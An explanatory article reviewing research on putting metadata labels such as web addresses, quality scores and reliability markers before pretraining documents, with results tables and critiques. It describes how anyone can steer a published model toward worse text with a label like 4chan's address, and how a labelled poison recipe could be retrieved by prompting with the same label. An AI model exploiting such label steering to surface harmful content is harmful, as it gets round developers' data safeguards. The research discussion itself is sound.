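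Suppose half the texts about Larkfield cigarettes are old advertisements and half are encyclopedia articles. After "Larkfield cigarettes are", the next word is "gentle" in 90% of the advertisements and 10% of the articles. Otherwise it is "harmful". A model trained without labels learns to give "gentle" the average probability, 50%. A model trained with the labels "advertisement" and "encyclopedia" can learn a separate probability for each kind of text, and a user who wants an encyclopedia's answer can put the label "encyclopedia" before the prompt. A user who supplies no label gets roughly the average, provided the model was also trained on some unlabelled text.

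A user can also exaggerate the effect of a label. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, weight each possible next token *x* by

*p*(*x*) × (*p*(*x* | *c*) / *p*(*x*))^γ.

With γ = 1, this is the ordinary labelled prediction, and a larger γ moves the result further from the unlabelled prediction. At their setting of 1.5, the "encyclopedia" label would lower the probability of "gentle" from 10% to about 4%.

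### Web addresses as labels

The easiest label to obtain is the web address, which Common Crawl records for every page. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the source website before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, a method they call MeCo. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks. With ordinary training, the model averaged 55.7 after 160 billion tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7.

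The final unlabelled stage is essential, because a model that trained with addresses throughout averaged only 50.3 when tested without them. The meaning of the address made no difference, since the average was still 56.7 when the researchers replaced each site's name with a random string. They conclude that the labels help mainly by showing the model which documents belong together. They trained each model only once, so a gain of one point is less certain than it looks, although they argue that repeated runs would vary little.

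*URLs Help, Topics Guide* gives qualified support for the use of addresses. Fan and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, the corpus of pages with high educational scores. With full addresses placed before the texts, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but only when each test question came with five solved examples. Without examples, the final averages were nearly equal, at 46.9 and 46.7. The researchers also tried MeCo and found no gain, perhaps because they used different training data and testing software.

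### Quality scores as labels

Fan and colleagues also tried the educational score as a label, and it did not help. Adding the score to the address even cancelled the address's benefit, lowering the average from 47.8 to 46.1. Later that year, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, repeated the experiment with more detailed labels. They tested every model without a label:

| Label before each document | Average on nine benchmarks |
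|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality score with three values | 46.6 |
| Quality score with two digits | 47.3 |
| Topic and format from a fixed list | 46.7 |
| Topic and format in a language model's own words | 47.3 |
| The same five new tokens on every document | 47.1 |

FineWeb-Edu had already dropped pages that score below 3, so the rounded score could only be 3, 4 or 5. The two-digit version runs from 25 to 50, so it can separate pages into up to 26 groups. *Beyond URLs* concludes that a label has to be detailed to speed up training. The five tokens in the last row of the table complicate this conclusion, because they contain no information about the document but account for a gain of 0.4 points, compared with 0.6 for the detailed score.

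The best amount of detail also depended on the label's position. When the researchers put the score after the document and trained the model to predict it, the three-value version did slightly better (47.1) than the two-digit version (46.8). They suspect that learning to predict the exact score weakened the model's other abilities.

Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, report much larger gains. They had a 30-billion-parameter language model rate documents from 1 to 5 for writing style, expertise, educational value, facts and efficiency, then give an overall score and a short critique. They converted the overall score into one of five labels, from "low" to "high". They then trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on a mix rich in mathematics and code, in which they had labelled only one mathematics source and one code source. The average score on eight benchmarks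 rose from 43.1 to 48.7.

The researchers also report that ordinary training needed up to 2.8 times as much compute to reach the same score. That figure includes the compute used for the ratings, but it comes from further training, on mathematics or code alone, of a model already trained on 95 billion tokens.

In another experiment, researchers trained the same starting model further on the broader mix, then tested it with each label. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

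| Label before the test question | Average on eight benchmarks | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 37.3 |
| Low | 46.6 | 38.4 |
| Medium-low | 50.4 | 46.5 |
| Medium | 52.2 | 46.8 |
| Medium-high | 53.1 | 50.5 |
| High | 51.7 | 42.8 |

A model trained on the same mix without labels also averaged 46.8, so labelled training brought no overall benefit to a user who didn't supply a label. The reported 53.1 was achieved with whichever label did best on the benchmarks, which a user could not know in advance. But "high", the obvious choice, also beat the model trained without labels by about five points, so picking the best label afterwards explains only a small part of the gain.

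Full critiques scored higher still, at 55.7, but the researchers chose among 50 possible critiques by their benchmark results. The same search raised the score of the model trained without labels from 46.8 to 49.6, so the fair comparison is between 55.7 and 49.6.

### Why the results differ

Cui and colleagues supplied the quality label at use time. Fan and colleagues tried this too, by putting "Quality Score: 5" before each question, but the average rose only from 46.6 to 47.0. Supplying the label at use time therefore may not explain the disagreement about quality labels.

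The subject matter probably matters more. Labelled training raised Cui and colleagues' average score by about 11 points on the half of their benchmarks that test mathematics or programming, but by only about 1.5 points on the other half, which test general knowledge and reading. None of the nine benchmarks in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* and *Beyond URLs* tests mathematics or programming. Cui and colleagues also found that labelling the whole mix worked no better on average than labelling only the mathematics and code, and they describe the quality ratings of web pages as noisier. Their result is therefore weak evidence that quality labels help with the ordinary web text that makes up most of a pretraining corpus.

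The experiments also used different judges. The FineWeb-Edu scores come from a small classifier that imitates a larger model, whereas Cui and colleagues had a larger model reason about each document before rating it. The model they trained was also five times the size. Because the experiments differ in all these ways, they can't show how much each difference matters.

### Steering the output

Besides speeding up training, labels can let users choose the kind of text a model produces. Korbak and colleagues tried this in 2023 with human preferences. As Gao and colleagues describe it, Korbak's team began each training document with a score from a reward model, a program that estimates how much people would like a text. Putting a high score in the prompt then led to text that people preferred. According to Cui and colleagues, the main aim was to reduce problems such as toxicity, not to make the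 model more capable.

Web addresses can serve the same purpose. When Gao and colleagues put Wikipedia's address in the prompt, their MeCo model's average toxicity score was a fraction of the ordinary model's score without a prompt. The address also lowered the ordinary model's score, but not as much. On a set of common-sense questions, a trivia site's address raised accuracy from 54.7% to 60.9%, and the address of the forum 4chan lowered it to 53.6%.

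The 4chan result shows that a user can ask for bad text as easily as for good text. A company that runs a chatbot can set the label and keep users from changing it, but once a developer publishes the model, anyone can choose the label.

### Whether a label changes what a model repeats as true

A more ambitious hope is that a warning will stop a model from absorbing a false claim. Being able to steer a model doesn't guarantee this, because the model might learn that Larkfields are "gentle" in advertisements and "harmful" in encyclopedias, and still give either answer when nobody specifies a source.

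Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the idea in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024), using invented aliases for famous people. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions, such as "xyz" meaning Cleopatra, and on separate questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings. The "reliable" string preceded definitions that always agreed with the answers, and the "unreliable" string preceded definitions that never did.

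The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with the same two strings but no questions. When they asked about the new aliases, the model drew more on the definitions marked with the reliable string. No text had stated which string was reliable, so the model could have learned this only from how well each string's definitions matched the answers.

The effect was consistent over 20 runs but small, and the unreliable string did not block false definitions completely. In the first stage, models answered slightly worse with a false definition than with none. In a more direct test, the model was asked whom an alias stood for. New definitions marked with a string the model had never trained on had more influence there than those marked with the reliable string, and this result is unexplained.

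A reliable label can also make errors more influential. In one variant of the experiment, the definitions after the reliable string were usually true but sometimes false. The false ones affected answers more than true definitions after the unreliable string did. A label naming a trusted medical society might likewise make the society's mistakes harder to correct.

"Reliable" in this experiment means only that a definition helps predict other training texts. If ten years of leaflets repeat the 2008 advice to stay in bed for five days, the old guidelines would predict those leaflets well, and the model might learn to rely on text with their label even though the advice is out of date. A warning in plain English could work better than a random string, because the model has already learned what "false" means, but this experiment doesn't test that.

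### Training on corrected falsehoods

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, propose using false claims as lessons. They call their method model immunization. A developer fine-tunes a model on claims that fact-checkers have refuted, each marked as false and paired with a correction. The proposal has four rules:

- **Dosage:** false claims with corrections make up about 5–10% of the fine-tuning text.
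- **Labelling:** every false claim has an explicit marker and a correction.
- **Quarantine:** the developer stores the false claims separately and records where each came from.
- **Diversity:** the claims cover many subjects, languages and styles of misinformation.

The researchers combined 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers and fine-tuned four models of between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. The models rejected 45.8% of a separate set of 200 false claims before the training and 76.0% afterwards. Some of the effect carried over to another subject in another test, where a model trained only on false health claims rejected 84.2% of new false claims about health and 61.8% of those about politics.

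These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The study compares the fine-tuned models with the original ones, so the gains also include any effect of the 30,609 ordinary questions. Fine-tuning the same models on those questions alone would show what the false claims contributed. The rejection test contains only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. Raza and colleagues list excessive refusal as an open problem. Three of the four models improved by exactly 31.5 percentage points on that test, a coincidence worth checking in a repeat of the experiment.

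The method also depends on clear cases. Fact-checkers had already examined every claim, and under the proposal, contested claims would get extra human oversight. That is feasible for 1,611 claims, but it doesn't give a program a way to decide which of several billion web pages should carry a warning.

### Labels of fact and labels of judgement

The criteria a label needs depend on what it states. A label of fact records something about a document's origin, while a label of judgement evaluates the text. Some labels, such as a genre, lie in between. All of these could go in front of the museum page:

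| Label | Where it comes from | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | The crawler's records | The site may have copied the page from another |
| Date of the crawl | The crawler's records | The advertisement is from 1954 |
| "Advertisement" | A classifier | The page also contains the curator's note |
| "Quality: 3 out of 5" | A rubric and a judge | One number combines several properties |
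| "Health claims false" | Someone who knows the medical facts | The curator's health claims are true |

The address meets all four demands on an operational criterion almost perfectly. Every page has one, nobody needs to agree on a definition, copying it takes almost no work, and errors are rare. But it doesn't indicate quality, since the model can't tell from an address whether the museum is trustworthy.

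A warning, like a truth filter, requires someone to decide which claims are false. It also has to apply to the right words. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* and *Beyond URLs* split long documents into parts and repeated the label before each one. A web address is correct for every part, but a warning may not be. If the museum page were long enough to split, "health claims false" could appear directly before the curator's statement that smoking causes lung cancer.

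Faults in a rubric also carry over to its scores. Cui and colleagues print a judge's ratings of a geometry lesson that covers statements such as "If I live in Los Angeles, then I live in California." The judge called the lesson's facts accurate but gave them only 3 out of 5 because they were common knowledge. The rubric combines accuracy and density in one score, so a 3 could describe either a correct lesson or a partly wrong one.

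In programming, the "high" label selected a style. One benchmark, MBPP, runs a program by calling a function with a particular name. With the label "high", the model often gave functions longer, more descriptive names, and it scored 21.8%, compared with 49.6% without a label. When the prompt included the required name, the score with "high" rose to 59.4%, but the score with "low" was 61.5%, so the label did not separate good programs from bad ones on this test.

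Labelling can also reproduce the effect of a biased filter. If the judge labels Hill English documents "high" half as often as others, the dialect's share falls from 5% of the corpus to 2.6% of the documents marked "high", the same share that an equally biased filter would leave. A model trained on the labelled corpus has still trained on the other Hill English documents, so it may understand the dialect better than one trained on the filtered corpus. But a user who always asks for "high" is likely to get less of the dialect.

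### Correcting a wrong label

A user can sometimes correct for a wrong or unhelpful label without retraining the model. When Cui and colleagues trained a model on code alone, it solved 36.0% of the HumanEval problems when prompted with the label "high" and 44.8% with "medium-low". Only about 3.5% of the training documents had the top score. Switching labels took a one-line change to the prompt. A developer who had deleted everything below "high" would have had to recover the other documents and train again.

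Keeping the lower-rated documents also helped in mathematics. Cui and colleagues trained models on documents from the top one, two or three quality levels. Adding the lower levels improved the results, and the model limited to the top level got worse with longer training, probably because the training repeated a small set of documents too many times. This supports keeping text of mixed quality, but it doesn't show how much the labels contributed, because all three models were trained on labelled documents.

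Labels are easy to revise if the developer stores them separately from the text. A developer who marked the 2008 guideline "current advice" can change the label to "superseded" in 2018. But changing the file doesn't change a model already trained on the old label, so the correction helps only the next model or one that receives further training. Cui and colleagues suggest updating labels during training, but in their experiments they fixed the labels before training. A factual label, such as "published by the medical society in 2008", avoids the problem because it stays true when the advice changes.

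Labelling a page instead of deleting it lets anyone who receives the corpus inspect a doubtful decision and reverse it. A deleted page may still be in Common Crawl, but someone who receives only the filtered corpus can't tell what is missing. To make labelling decisions reviewable, the labels should record who or what assigned them and under which rubric. The next developer can't tell from a bare "low" whether the page was ungrammatical, false or written in a dialect the judge scored badly.

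Labelling is unsuitable for some texts because the model would still learn dangerous information from them. If a developer puts a warning before a working recipe for a poison, the recipe remains in the training text, and a user might later retrieve it by including the same warning in a prompt. The developer therefore still needs a rule for what to remove from such texts.
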